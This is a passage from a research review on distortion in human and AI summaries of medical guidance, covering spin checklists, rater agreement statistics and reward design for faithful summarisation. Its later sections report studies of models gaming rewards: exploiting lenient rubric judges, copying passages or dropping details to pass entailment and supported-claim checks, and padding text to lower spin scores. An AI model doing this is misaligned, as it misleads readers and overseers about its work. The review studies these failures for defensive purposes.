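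*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared the texts that human raters chose with those they rejected, and found a bias against hedges. Raters did not favour emphatic language either, as phrases that stress certainty were slightly more common in the rejected texts. A reward model showed much the same pattern, scoring plain statements 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones lower still. This fits the errors in summaries fairly well, since a model that has learned to avoid hedges would write "drug D relieves pain" instead of "drug D may relieve pain", without adding "definitely".

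*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers. Reward models consistently preferred the version with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad.

This bias persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including some of the best available. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to factual and mathematical questions. An ideal reward model would rank an unhedged right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and an unhedged wrong answer. All five preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy in picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer contained the hedge.

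*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured vague and jargon-filled answers more than people did. Language models may therefore learn to write some things that please neither patients nor doctors.

Preference training also seems to change how models write. According to *Relying on the Unreliable*, preference-trained models used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while models without this training did the reverse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews other explanations for overconfidence, including instruction tuning, training on text written by other models, and imitation of how people express uncertainty. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the problem to a small set of model components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. It suggests that post-training (the instruction and preference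 training that follows the initial training on text) may strengthen this tendency, but it examined only instruction-tuned models, so it could not compare them with versions from before post-training.

All these experiments concern a model's confidence in its own answers, but a summary has to convey someone else's confidence. A rater who dislikes "I'm not sure" might still value "the panel suggests" as useful information, even though both express caution. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would count how often the same model turned "suggest" into "recommend" before and after preference training.

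Zahraei and colleagues measured summaries before and after preference training. On documents about health, science and social groups, summaries by Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, were faithful 91% of the time before this training and 36% afterwards. The share that reversed the claim without indicating it rose from 6% to 47%, while visible hedging hardly increased. They then trained a smaller model twice, once on the usual preference data and once on data in which the preferred answer was a faithful summary of the disputed claim. The new data halved the gap in faithfulness between agreeable and disputed claims, from 21.6 to 10.7 percentage points.

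This is strong evidence that the choice of preferred answers affects faithfulness. Zahraei and colleagues propose that the usual data penalise summaries that repeat harmful or false claims, even when the source makes them. The rise in reversals therefore probably did not come from a preference for confident prose. It supports a link between preference training and distortion, but it does not show that models distort findings for the same reason as researchers trying to please an editor.

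### The habit of generalising

Peters and colleagues argue that people, including scientists, generalise automatically. They start with how much work a precise claim would take. Suppose three yes-or-no facts about a patient might matter, such as being over 65, having kidney disease and being pregnant. These give 2³ = 8 kinds of patient, and 2⁸ = 256 ways of dividing them into those a claim covers and those it does not. With five facts, there are 32 kinds of patient and more than four billion ways to divide them. Nobody can check them all, so people ignore most possible qualifications.

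Experiments on memory and judgement support the idea that people generalise out of automatic habit. In one that Peters and colleagues describe, participants tried to memorise statements about invented animals and misremembered 63.5% of those about "many" animals as generic claims. Making the task more mentally demanding did not significantly change the error rate. In another, people who learned that 30% of an invented species had a feature tended to accept the generic claim that the species had it. People who heard only the generic claim expected over 90% of the animals to have the feature.

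Most of the evidence on scientists themselves concerns what they publish. One review of 1,149 psychology articles found at least one generic in 89%, and generics were no more common in articles with larger samples. Another review, of public statements by bodies such as the American Psychological Association, found overgeneralisations in 62.5%, such as applying laboratory measures of aggression to real-world violence. These statements resemble guidance, so this kind of error can enter before anyone writes a summary.

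Peters and colleagues consider ignorance and dishonesty unlikely, so they infer that the cause is an unconscious bias. That inference is reasonable for most articles but less so for policy statements, since an association that wants a policy has a motive to sound certain. The experiments also used only Western participants and fictional animals. The argument about 256 divisions applies best to someone working out how far a new finding extends. Someone summarising a guideline has an easier job, because the panel has already decided whom the advice covers. The memory experiments are more relevant to that person, who may read "adults over 65 without kidney disease" and write "older adults" an hour later.

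A model has no such memory problem when the guideline is in its input. If it has the same habit, it probably learned it from human writing that is full of generics. If so, the habit should appear before preference training and be weaker in models trained on text with fewer generics. The studies of model summaries tested neither prediction. Imitation of scientific writing does not fully explain the habit either, because the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested generalised much more than both the articles and the experts who summarised them. The models may be imitating popular writing, or preference training may exaggerate a habit they already had.

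### Causes that people and models do not share

An exciting result can bring a researcher a promotion and a company more sales. Internal documents about gabapentin, in which staff discussed how to spin findings, show that these motives sometimes lead to spin, although Chiu and colleagues could not establish that industry funding makes spin more common overall. A model has no career or shares to benefit from spin. Its developer has a commercial interest in answers that users like, but that interest affects summaries through training, so it is a form of audience reward. Rules on declaring conflicts of interest may reduce spin among researchers, but they offer no obvious way to correct a model's summary.

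The way negation suppresses a model's retrieval of an answer has no established human counterpart. A tired journalist can also miss a "not" but would probably catch it on a second reading, whereas a model may register the "not" and still give the answer that the word rules out.

The case that people and models err for the same reasons looks weakest for reversals in general. Letrud and Hernes suspected that many researchers who cited critics of the Hawthorne effect as its supporters had not read the critique. The models that Zahraei and colleagues tested were given the whole document and still changed its claim. Telling authors to read what they cite might prevent many human reversals, but it would not have helped these models.

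The table shows how strong the evidence is that each cause leads to each error. "Shown" means direct evidence, usually from an experiment, "plausible" means indirect evidence, and "unsupported" means little or no evidence. Each cell gives the rating for people first and then for models, with a dash where the cause does not apply. Spin inherited from a source is the only link with direct evidence for both people and models, and for people that evidence concerns what readers believed, not what they wrote. Removing spin from abstracts is therefore the remedy most likely to help both human and machine summarisers. The reversals rated "shown" for models under audience reward are limited to claims that the models treat as false.

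| Cause | Spin | Overgeneralisation | Strength or certainty raised | Omission | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion in the source | Shown / shown | Plausible / plausible | Plausible / plausible | Plausible / plausible | Plausible / plausible |
| Length limit | Plausible / unsupported | Plausible / plausible | Unsupported / plausible | Plausible / shown | Unsupported / plausible |
| Audience reward, including preference training | Plausible / plausible | Plausible / plausible | Plausible / plausible | Plausible / plausible | Unsupported / shown |
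| Habit of generalising | Unsupported / unsupported | Shown / plausible | Unsupported / unsupported | Plausible / unsupported | Unsupported / unsupported |
| Career or financial motive | Shown / – | Plausible / – | Plausible / – | Plausible / – | Unsupported / – |
| Weak suppression under negation | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / plausible |

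## Using spin-detection instruments on model summaries

Many errors in model summaries look like human spin, so it would save work if raters could score them with existing checklists. The two most relevant are Boutron and colleagues' 2010 scheme for randomised trials and Yavchitz and colleagues' classification for systematic reviews. Nobody appears to have validated either on summaries of guidance.

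### What the instruments compare

A rater using the Boutron scheme checks a paper's conclusions against its own results, whereas a rater of a model summary checks the summary against its source. If an abstract calls an unproven treatment effective and a model repeats this, a rater using the Boutron scheme will find spin in the summary, even though the model reproduced the abstract faithfully. To judge the model, the rater has to take the source's wording as the baseline, even where it is wrong, and record the source's faults separately.

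*Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* (Velde, van Heteren and colleagues, 2021) includes an item that checks whether the abstract's conclusion is stronger than the one in the full text. Of the 87 papers examined, 11 (13%) had a stronger conclusion in the abstract, whereas 65 (75%) contained spin of some kind. A score that combined all the items would therefore mostly measure faults in the paper, not faults its authors introduced when they summarised it.

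Both schemes also cover only distortion that favours the treatment. Yavchitz and colleagues kept this limit because earlier schemes had it and because a uniform definition made it easier to rank types of spin by severity. A rater who followed their definition would find no spin in Gemini's claim that the NHS wants smokers to quit by methods other than vaping.

People make errors in this direction too. *Reverse Spin Bias* (2026) describes 20 systematic reviews that played down e-cigarettes for quitting smoking or medical cannabis for pain. Some discredited the primary studies, appealed to fear or omitted findings. The paper collects examples, so it does not show how common the problem is.

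### Which items transfer

The table sorts the main items of the two schemes by how well they fit a summary of guidance.

| Original item | Scheme | Fit | Version for a summary of guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation for practice that the findings do not support | Yavchitz | Transfers | Recommendation that the source does not make |
| Extrapolation to a different population or setting | Yavchitz | Transfers | Advice extended to people or settings the source does not cover |
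| Extrapolation to a different treatment | Yavchitz | Transfers | Advice on a class of drugs applied to one drug, or the reverse |
| Selective reporting of harms | Yavchitz | Transfers | Warning omitted |
| Title that claims an unsupported benefit | Yavchitz | Transfers | Heading or first line firmer than the advice |
| Direction of effect missing when it favours the comparison treatment | Yavchitz | Needs rewording | Direction of the advice missing, whichever way it points |
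| Wide confidence interval not reported | Yavchitz | Needs rewording | Low certainty of evidence not reported |
| Benefit claimed despite biased studies, unpublished results or inconsistent results (three items) | Yavchitz | Needs rewording | Low certainty of evidence not reported |
| Two treatments called equivalent after a nonsignificant result | Both | Needs rewording | "No recommendation" reported as "either option is fine" |
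| Focus on a subgroup with a significant result | Boutron | Needs rewording | Exception reported as the rule |
| Benefit claimed without mention of the nonsignificant primary outcome | Boutron | Needs rewording | Advice reported without its main condition |
| Focus on improvement within one group of patients | Boutron | Does not apply | – |
| Conflicts of interest, number of studies or mix of study designs not reported | Yavchitz | Does not apply | – |

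Four of the Yavchitz items can be merged into one because a panel that uses GRADE has already accounted in its certainty rating for the problems they cover. A rater only has to check whether the summary keeps that rating.

This also spares the rater some awkward decisions. Galdino-Santos, Elagami and colleagues (2026), in *Spin and reporting quality in systematic reviews of nonrandomized studies*, applied the Yavchitz items to 26 reviews of dental fillings and crowns. They had to decide when a confidence interval is "wide", and for ratio estimates they chose a gap of more than 1.0 between its ends. In the albumin review that Yavchitz and colleagues use to illustrate a wide interval, the interval for all patients runs from 0.95 to 1.28. That gap of 0.33 would not count as wide under the new rule, although the interval for patients with burns (0.91 to 2.78) still would.

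The items that do not apply to guidance could still suit a summary of a research paper, but a rater who used them to score summaries of guidance would get alarming results. Galdino-Santos and colleagues found spin in 92% of the dental abstracts. The two most common types, found in nine abstracts each, were failing to report conflicts of interest and ignoring that the review mixed different kinds of study. Nearly every short summary of a guideline would fail the item on conflicts of interest, but the omission would harm hardly any patients.

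Boutron's severity scale also needs changing. As Lockyer and colleagues describe it, a conclusion that would otherwise have "high" spin drops to "moderate" if it expresses some uncertainty or calls for further trials. A model could therefore lower its score by ending every summary with "more research is needed", without correcting anything.

Velde and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they adapted existing criteria to trials with significant results. They dropped two criteria after testing their list on five papers. One was whether the conclusion took account of a high risk of bias, which they could not judge objectively. The other was whether the authors had assessed that risk, which gave better scores to papers that discussed their limitations badly than to papers that did not discuss them at all. A checklist for model summaries would have the same flaw if it scored only whether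 a summary mentions limitations.

### How well raters agree

Early researchers seldom checked whether two raters would agree. Chiu and colleagues found that 23 of 34 reports on spin used an instrument the investigators had made, and that only 11 had a pilot or reliability test. In 2023, *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* noted that the field still had no commonly accepted standard for classifying spin.

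Where researchers checked agreement between raters, it was reasonable. They usually report Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With the Boutron scheme, Lockyer and colleagues got 0.62 to 0.76 for different sections of a paper. Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, got 0.64 to 0.79.

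Training can quickly raise agreement between raters. In *Spin and Methodological Quality of Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* (Pires, Galdino-Santos and colleagues, 2026), kappa on the Yavchitz items rose from 0.70 to 0.94 after the raters met to agree on what the items meant. The sample was only 13 reviews, and high agreement does not show that the raters were right, because two people can learn to apply the same questionable rule.

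It would be a mistake to expect similar kappa values for model summaries, because kappa depends heavily on how common the rated problem is. Spin was common in the papers these researchers rated, often appearing in half of them or more, but serious errors in summaries of guidance may be much rarer.

### What rare errors do to the statistics

Suppose two raters each judge 100 statements from model summaries. They agree that 94 are sound and 2 are faulty, and each flags 2 more that the other accepts. Both kappa and its main rival, Gwet's AC1, use the same formula:

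(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa and AC1 differ in how they calculate chance agreement. Kappa uses how often each rater chose each verdict, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains. Here each rater flagged 4% of the statements, and two raters flagging at random at that rate would agree most of the time. AC1 instead multiplies the share of "faulty" verdicts by the share of "sound" ones and doubles the result, according to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*.

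- Observed agreement: (94 + 2) / 100 = 0.96
- Expected agreement for kappa: 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 0.923
- Kappa: (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) ≈ 0.48
- Expected agreement for AC1: 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 ≈ 0.077
- AC1: (0.96 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077) ≈ 0.96

Kappa looks poor because chance alone would give 92% agreement. That leaves under 8 percentage points for the raters to improve on chance, and they gained fewer than 4. AC1 looks excellent because its estimate of chance agreement shrinks towards zero as errors become rarer, which keeps AC1 close to the raw agreement.

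The next table keeps the number of disagreements at four and changes only how many faults the raters agree on.

| Both say sound | Both say faulty | Disagree | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 48 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 94 | 2 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 96 | 0 | 4 | 0.96 | −0.02 | 0.96 |

In the last row, the raters never agree on a fault, yet AC1 is still 0.96. That is a serious weakness of AC1 for a study meant to find faults. Kappa's weakness is that it depends on very few statements. If one rater in the middle row changed one verdict, so that both raters flagged three of the same statements, kappa would rise from 0.48 to 0.65.

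Statisticians disagree about which is better. Gwet objects that kappa calculates chance agreement from all the ratings, as if the raters had made every one at random. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) contrasts this objection with a reply by Kraemer and colleagues, who say that high reliability is hard to achieve when nearly all the cases are alike. On their view, the low kappa is informative, because raters who see almost only sound statements have given little evidence that they can recognise a faulty one.

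*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, but it also cites Vach and Gerke's warning that AC1 measures something different and does not fix kappa's problems. A popular scale calls kappas of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those above 0.80 "almost perfect", but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that these labels do not suit AC1.

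The safest course is to publish the four counts. They show that, of the six statements flagged by at least one rater, only two were flagged by both, which is more informative than either coefficient. Similarly, when pharmacists checked GPT-4's rewrite of the injectable medicines guide, only one of the three had spotted most of the problems. Researchers could also test their raters on a set in which half the summaries contain planted errors, so that both coefficients work properly. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, though, so the result would probably make the raters look better than they are.

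### Programs that look for spin

Trained raters are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate spin detection. DeSpin, a prototype from 2020, split the task into smaller steps, such as finding a trial's primary outcome and checking whether the paper reported it. It used language models fine-tuned on hand-labelled examples.

Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tried one of these steps using general-purpose models without extra training. They were looking for outcome switching, in which a paper reports a different outcome from the one the trial set out to measure. They gave the models 2,496 pairs of outcomes and asked whether the two matched. "Glycaemic control" counted as a match for a planned outcome of HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, but "systolic BP" did not count as a match for blood pressure, because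 it covers only one of the two readings.

Ajdovec and colleagues got their best result from a majority vote of three models. Its F1 score, which combines the share of matches found with the share of claimed matches that were right, was 0.78. Its accuracy was 90%, but answering "different" every time would have given 79%. Earlier researchers had reached F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.90 by training BERT, an older type of language model, on labelled pairs, but their data included duplicate pairs, which made the task easier. Ajdovec and colleagues did the work in 2024 and 2025 on a single graphics card, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, so their result is weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

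The prompts mattered a good deal. When Ajdovec and colleagues told the models to reject outcomes that the paper had only partly reported, Llama 3 8B became stricter and found 33% of the true matches instead of 58%. The labels would also need rethinking for guidance, because a broader term such as "glycaemic control" counts as a match for an outcome, but changing "adults over 65 without kidney disease" to "older adults" in a summary of guidance is an error.

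*Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Windisch, 2026) tested for spin without asking a model to recognise it. The study used 250 cancer trials from seven leading journals, and 104 of the trials had failed to meet their primary outcome. A model classified each trial as a success or failure from the abstract's conclusion alone, then from the full abstract. A conclusion was suspect if it suggested success when read alone but the full abstract showed failure.

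OpenAI's o1, the best of three models from 2024 or earlier, was right 92% of the time from the conclusions and 97% from the full abstracts. Ten failed trials looked successful from the conclusion only:

- Six conclusions did not mention the primary outcome.
- One reported an improvement in a subgroup.
- One mixed primary and secondary outcomes without saying which was which.
- Two correctly said which treatment had done better, but the model did not realise that this was the comparison treatment.

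The last two were false alarms. Among ten failed trials that the model judged correctly from the conclusion, only one conclusion left out the primary outcome for the whole group of patients. Windisch did not have every conclusion rated for spin, so how much the method missed is unknown. It would miss any conclusion that reports the failure but still overstates the treatment's benefits.

This test could suit guidance better than either checklist. Evaluators would ask a model whether the summary advises for or against drug D for a typical patient, then ask the same question about the full guideline. A mismatch in either direction would flag a possible reversal, so the method would catch Gemini's error on vaping as easily as an error that favours the treatment. It also avoids asking models directly about spin, which many of the models Yun and colleagues tested were poor at recognising.

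The model might still base its answer on training data about a well-known drug rather than on the text, although replacing the drug's name in both texts would help. Its answers could also vary between readings. In the financial study by Lee and colleagues, models changed their judgement 7% of the time when they reread the same report. If this test were equally noisy and reversals occurred in 1% of summaries, 1,000 summaries would produce about 10 real reversals and 70 false alarms. A text's advice for or against a drug is usually clearer than a company's outlook, so the noise should be lower, and asking several times would reduce it further.

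### How a reversal gets past an automatic check

Developers more often rely on general checks of faithfulness, and three common kinds can each miss a reversal.

The simplest measures compare the words in a summary with those in the original. If a summary changes "we suggest not using drug D routinely" to "we suggest using drug D routinely", it scores very well because all its words appear in the original. A correct paraphrase, "The panel advises against routine use of drug D", scores badly because it shares only "drug" and "D" with the original. If a summary changes "use drug E rather than drug F" to "use drug F rather than drug E", a program that ignores word order finds no difference. Measures that compare meanings instead of spellings do better on paraphrases, but GPT-4's rewrites of the injectable medicines guide scored highly on one of these despite their errors.

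Ajdovec and colleagues' results show the same limitation on a different task, deciding whether two outcomes match. Simple comparisons of words or letters reached F1 scores of only 0.60 to 0.65, because the decision requires medical knowledge and depends on which outcome is broader.

Entailment checks test whether each sentence of a summary follows from the source. In principle, they should catch a lost "not" or a swapped drug, since either error makes the sentence contradict the source. But another language model usually makes the judgement, and models can mishandle negation. Some checks also average the results across sentences, so a summary with nine supported sentences and one that reverses a recommendation might score 0.9.

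Other reversals would pass even a perfect entailment check. "A specialist may consider drug D after first-line treatment has failed" follows from the drug D recommendation, but a summary that says only this presents the exception as the rule. The ambiguous sentence "The guideline does not recommend drug D" would pass if the panel had made no recommendation, and a summary of an outdated edition would pass when checked against that edition. These failures follow from the definition of entailment, but finding out how often the checks miss a plain reversal in guidance requires an experiment.

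The third kind of check needs no source. It involves asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differ in meaning, on the theory that made-up answers will vary. The usual measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and calculates −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If five of ten answers say "offer drug D" and five say "do not offer drug D", the entropy is 0.69. If all ten say "offer drug D", the entropy is zero even if the advice is wrong, so a model that consistently gives outdated advice would pass.

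Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, show that this can fail badly. They tested four models on seven sets of questions, usually sampling ten answers per question. One set used invented financial texts full of similar names and figures. When a model's answer on this set was faulty, all the sampled answers fell into a single group 99% of the time, so the entropy was zero. On a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions, this happened with 39% of faulty answers.

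The 99% may include mistakes that were not identical. A program grouped the answers by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, so it may have put answers with slightly different names or figures into one group. Some GPT-5.4 results support this. On the financial texts, the standard measure did no better than guessing, but a version that tracked small differences gave a faulty case a higher score than a sound one 75% of the time. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, even that version did no better than guessing.

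The errors in this test were swapped names and figures, not reversed advice, but a grouping program that misses a changed figure might also miss a dropped "not".

### A scoring sheet for guidance

A rater can check a recommendation part by part, which neither spin checklists nor automatic checks do. Before reading any summary, the rater records each part of the source recommendation. The rater then marks each part as the same, changed or missing in the summary, and notes which way it changed, so that added caution is picked up as well as added confidence. The rater records the direction of the recommendation separately for the typical patient and for the patient covered by an exception.

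Here are two summaries of the drug D recommendation:

- Summary A: "Older adults should not take drug D. The evidence for this advice is limited."
- Summary B: "Drug D is an option for adults over 65 without kidney disease, after specialist review (conditional recommendation, low-certainty evidence)."

| Part | Source | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Routine use of drug D | Changed: any use | Changed: use after specialist review |
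| Direction for the typical patient | Against | Same | Reversed: for |
| Direction after first-line treatment has failed | May be considered | Changed: against | Same |
| Strength | Conditional | Changed: stronger | Same |
| Certainty of evidence | Low | Same | Same |
| Population | Adults over 65 without kidney disease | Changed: broader | Same |
| Conditions | First-line treatment has failed, and a specialist has reviewed the case | Both missing | Failure of first-line treatment missing |
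| Issuing body and date | Not in the text | Not scored | Not scored |
| Anything added | – | Nothing | Nothing |

Summary A gets two parts right and Summary B gets four, but B is probably more harmful. B presents the drug as an option for patients for whom the panel advised against routine use. A gives those patients roughly the right advice but fails the smaller group whose first treatment did not work. A total of correct parts would rank B above A, so the sheet should not produce one. Researchers can instead report each row separately and give a separate count of reversals.

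A spin checklist would flag Summary B for making a recommendation that the source does not support, but it would miss the errors in Summary A, which all make the drug look worse.

For each change, the rater also has to decide whether a reader would act differently because of it. This judgment separates harmless rewordings from dangerous ones, but it is also where raters are most likely to disagree, much as Velde and colleagues could not agree on an objective way to judge whether a conclusion allowed for bias. Clinicians who treat the condition should make this judgment, and a pilot should measure their agreement on it separately. Otherwise, high agreement on easy rows such as the population could hide low agreement on which errors matter.

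## Training models to summarise guidance faithfully

Developers can also use a check that grades finished summaries to score a model's outputs during training. The errors it misses then matter more, because training pushes the model towards whatever the check fails to penalise. Nobody appears to have published a model trained specifically to summarise guidance, so the best evidence comes from work on news, hospital records and question answering.

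### Entailment as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, took the score from an entailment check:

1. Train a model on ordinary examples of articles and summaries, and keep a fixed copy of it.
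2. Have the model summarise an article.
3. Ask an entailment classifier how likely it is that the summary follows from the article. The reward is the logarithm of that probability, so 90% earns −0.1 and 10% earns −2.3.
4. Apply a penalty for drifting away from the fixed copy, so that the model does not forget how to write a normal summary.
5. Adjust the model and repeat.

The share of one-sentence BBC news summaries that passed the classifier rose from 64% to 95% after training. Human raters found that the article fully supported only 57% of the trained model's summaries, up from 27%. Because the classifier also served as the training reward, its pass rate is a poor measure of how much the training achieved.

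Some of the improvement came from leaving out details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's result for a summary changed during training, and in 27 of them the summary had lost a detail such as a time, a place or a reason. One summary first described people as arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" and later only as "arrested". The summaries from a much smaller model halved in length. A summary of the guideline on drug D could similarly leave out the exception, and everything that remained would still follow from the guideline.

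Entailment scores also match human judgements of faithfulness only roughly. Williams compared three such measures with human ratings of 51 clinical trial summaries, and the best had a correlation of only 0.30 with ratings of overall faithfulness. The measures matched the ratings least well on unsupported claims, the most common fault in those summaries.

### Learning from pairs of summaries

Preference training can do without a numerical reward. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model sees two summaries of the same source, one labelled better, and learns to raise the probability of the better one relative to the other. The loss that training minimises is:

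loss = −log σ(β × [log(*p*(better) / *p*₀(better)) − log(*p*(worse) / *p*₀(worse))])

Here *p* is the probability the model gives a whole summary, *p*₀ is the probability from a fixed copy of the original model, and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start of training, *p* equals *p*₀, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better summary and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.22 with β = 1 but only to 0.66 with β = 0.05. A small β therefore lets the model move further from the original.

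The strongest recent result for medical summaries came from this method. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise hospital stays. The model wrote eight summaries for each of 2,160 prompts. A second model split them into claims and compared each claim with the patient's records. Liu and colleagues kept a pair of summaries only if one did clearly better on this check and the two contained a similar number of claims, which left 1,513 pairs.

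When assessed with the checking model that had chosen the training pairs, the share of claims that the records contradicted fell from 10.7% to 1.9% after training. An assessment with GPT-4o showed a smaller fall, from 11.6% to 6.4%, and is safer to rely on because GPT-4o had no part in the training. The trained model's summaries also contained more supported claims on average, so the improvement did not come from including less information. Two researchers in the field, who did not know which model had written each summary, preferred the trained model's summaries for faithfulness in 56 of 100 comparisons and the original model's in 18.

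Surprisingly, only about 29% of the checking model's most confident flags for contradictions were right. Single errors seem to matter less when the two summaries in each pair differ by several flagged claims, as they did here (0.5 against 4.8 on average). This is less reassuring for guidance, where two summaries can differ by only one wrong word.

The rules about length and content also helped. When Liu and colleagues removed them, the share of claims in which GPT-4o detected contradictions rose from 7.4% to 8.6%, repetition rose from 2% to 9%, and the summaries contained fewer supported claims.

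### Checklists as rewards

A checklist splits quality into items that a judge, usually another language model, marks as met or not met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had a model write 7 to 20 items for each prompt and label them "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall". The reward is the weighted share of desired items met and pitfalls avoided. For drug D, an essential item might be "advises against routine use" and a pitfall might be "adds a condition that the panel did not set". The part-by-part scoring sheet for human raters would supply most of the items.

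*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) recommends that each checklist item be objective and cover a single point. This matters for the drug D exception, which has two requirements. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) analysed 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly credited an answer during training. In about a third, the item had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. In another 17%, the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar fault, in which judges give high scores to answers that lack the required information, and reports better results on medical tasks after adding explicit checks for this.

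Models learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the medical items it newly marked as "met", and this share rose to 65% as training went on. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The checklist itself remained flawed even with a better judge. Three leading models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 86% of prompts when given the checklist, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much wordier. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that 90% of the checklist's weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% went to correctness or to things an answer should avoid. A checklist for summaries of guidance would need to put far more weight on what a summary should avoid.

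*ConRub-Med* (2026) cites evidence of a persistent gap between checklists written by experts and those written by models. In *G-CARL* (2026), which trains a model to explain medical reports to patients, a model drafts each checklist and clinicians correct it. This compromise should suit guidelines well, because one corrected checklist can be used for every summary of the same recommendation.

### What the share of supported claims misses

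A common reward is the share of a summary's claims that the source supports. Suppose a full summary of the drug D recommendation makes six claims, covering the direction, population, strength, certainty, exception and date. If a summary omits the exception but gets the other five claims right, it scores 5/5, the same as a complete summary's 6/6. A summary that makes all six claims scores 5/6 whether its one error is a reversed direction or a wrong date.

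It helps to weight claims by how much harm an error would do, for example 8 for the direction, 4 each for the population and the exception, 2 for the strength, and 1 for anything else. It also helps to measure coverage, the share of the five critical parts (all but the date) that the summary reports correctly. The last column is weighted accuracy multiplied by coverage.

| Summary | Share supported | Weighted accuracy | Coverage | Product |
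|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 6/6 = 1.00 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong date | 5/6 = 0.83 | 19/20 = 0.95 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Exception missing | 5/5 = 1.00 | 16/16 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Direction reversed | 5/6 = 0.83 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Correct direction and nothing else | 1/1 = 1.00 | 8/8 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.20 |

The new score separates the first four summaries sensibly but ranks the last two in the wrong order. "The panel advises against routine use of drug D" gives little detail, but it is much safer than a detailed summary that recommends the drug. The other parts of the score should never make up for a reversal, whatever their weights, so the simplest fix is to give any summary that reverses a recommendation a score of zero. The score then depends heavily on the checker identifying reversals correctly, and the checker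 may also misread a "not".

Liu and colleagues' score for choosing pairs already includes versions of both terms. It adds 1 for a supported claim, subtracts 3 for a contradicted one and 0.5 for one that the records do not address, and adds a further 0.25 for every claim, up to 12 claims. The complete summary of drug D scores 7.5 and the one without the exception scores 6.25. But a summary that replaced the exception with a true remark about the panel's voting procedure would also score 7.5, and the summary with the reversed recommendation would score 3.5, the same as the one with the wrong date. Counting claims works tolerably for a hospital stay, where no short list of essential facts exists in advance, but such a list does exist for a recommendation.

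*SUMONE* (2026), which trains a model to summarise an AI agent's history, measures coverage by having a model try to reconstruct hidden parts of the history from the summary. A judge scores both how much the model recovers and how much of its reconstruction is right. A length penalty stops the summariser from keeping everything.

Models do learn to exploit gaps in the simple reward. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from supplied passages, using the share of supported sentences as the reward. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B with this reward alone and with an added penalty for either drifting from the original model or copying.

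| Training | Reward | Text copied from the passages | Average length | Refusals | Contained the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 39% | 74 words | 6% | 46% |
| Plain reward | 99% | 73% | 14 words | 0% | 28% |
| With drift penalty | 92% | 39% | 60 words | 15% | 42% |
| With copying penalty | 92% | 12% | 37 words | 65% | 20% |

Every version raised the reward but gave fewer right answers. Pham and colleagues' own method credits a sentence only if the model wrote it, the passages support it and it says more than the question did. It also scores each sentence separately, so a good sentence in a bad answer keeps its credit. Across four models and five sets of questions, the method cut the median error rate in the models' own sentences by 38% and gave readers 46% more supported sentences.

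Leaving faithfulness out of the reward also carries risks. In *GRACE* (2026), training a small model only to get answers right lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning from 68% to 64%, according to one judge. Adding a reward for faithful reasoning steps raised both accuracy and faithfulness.

### Pairs that isolate one error

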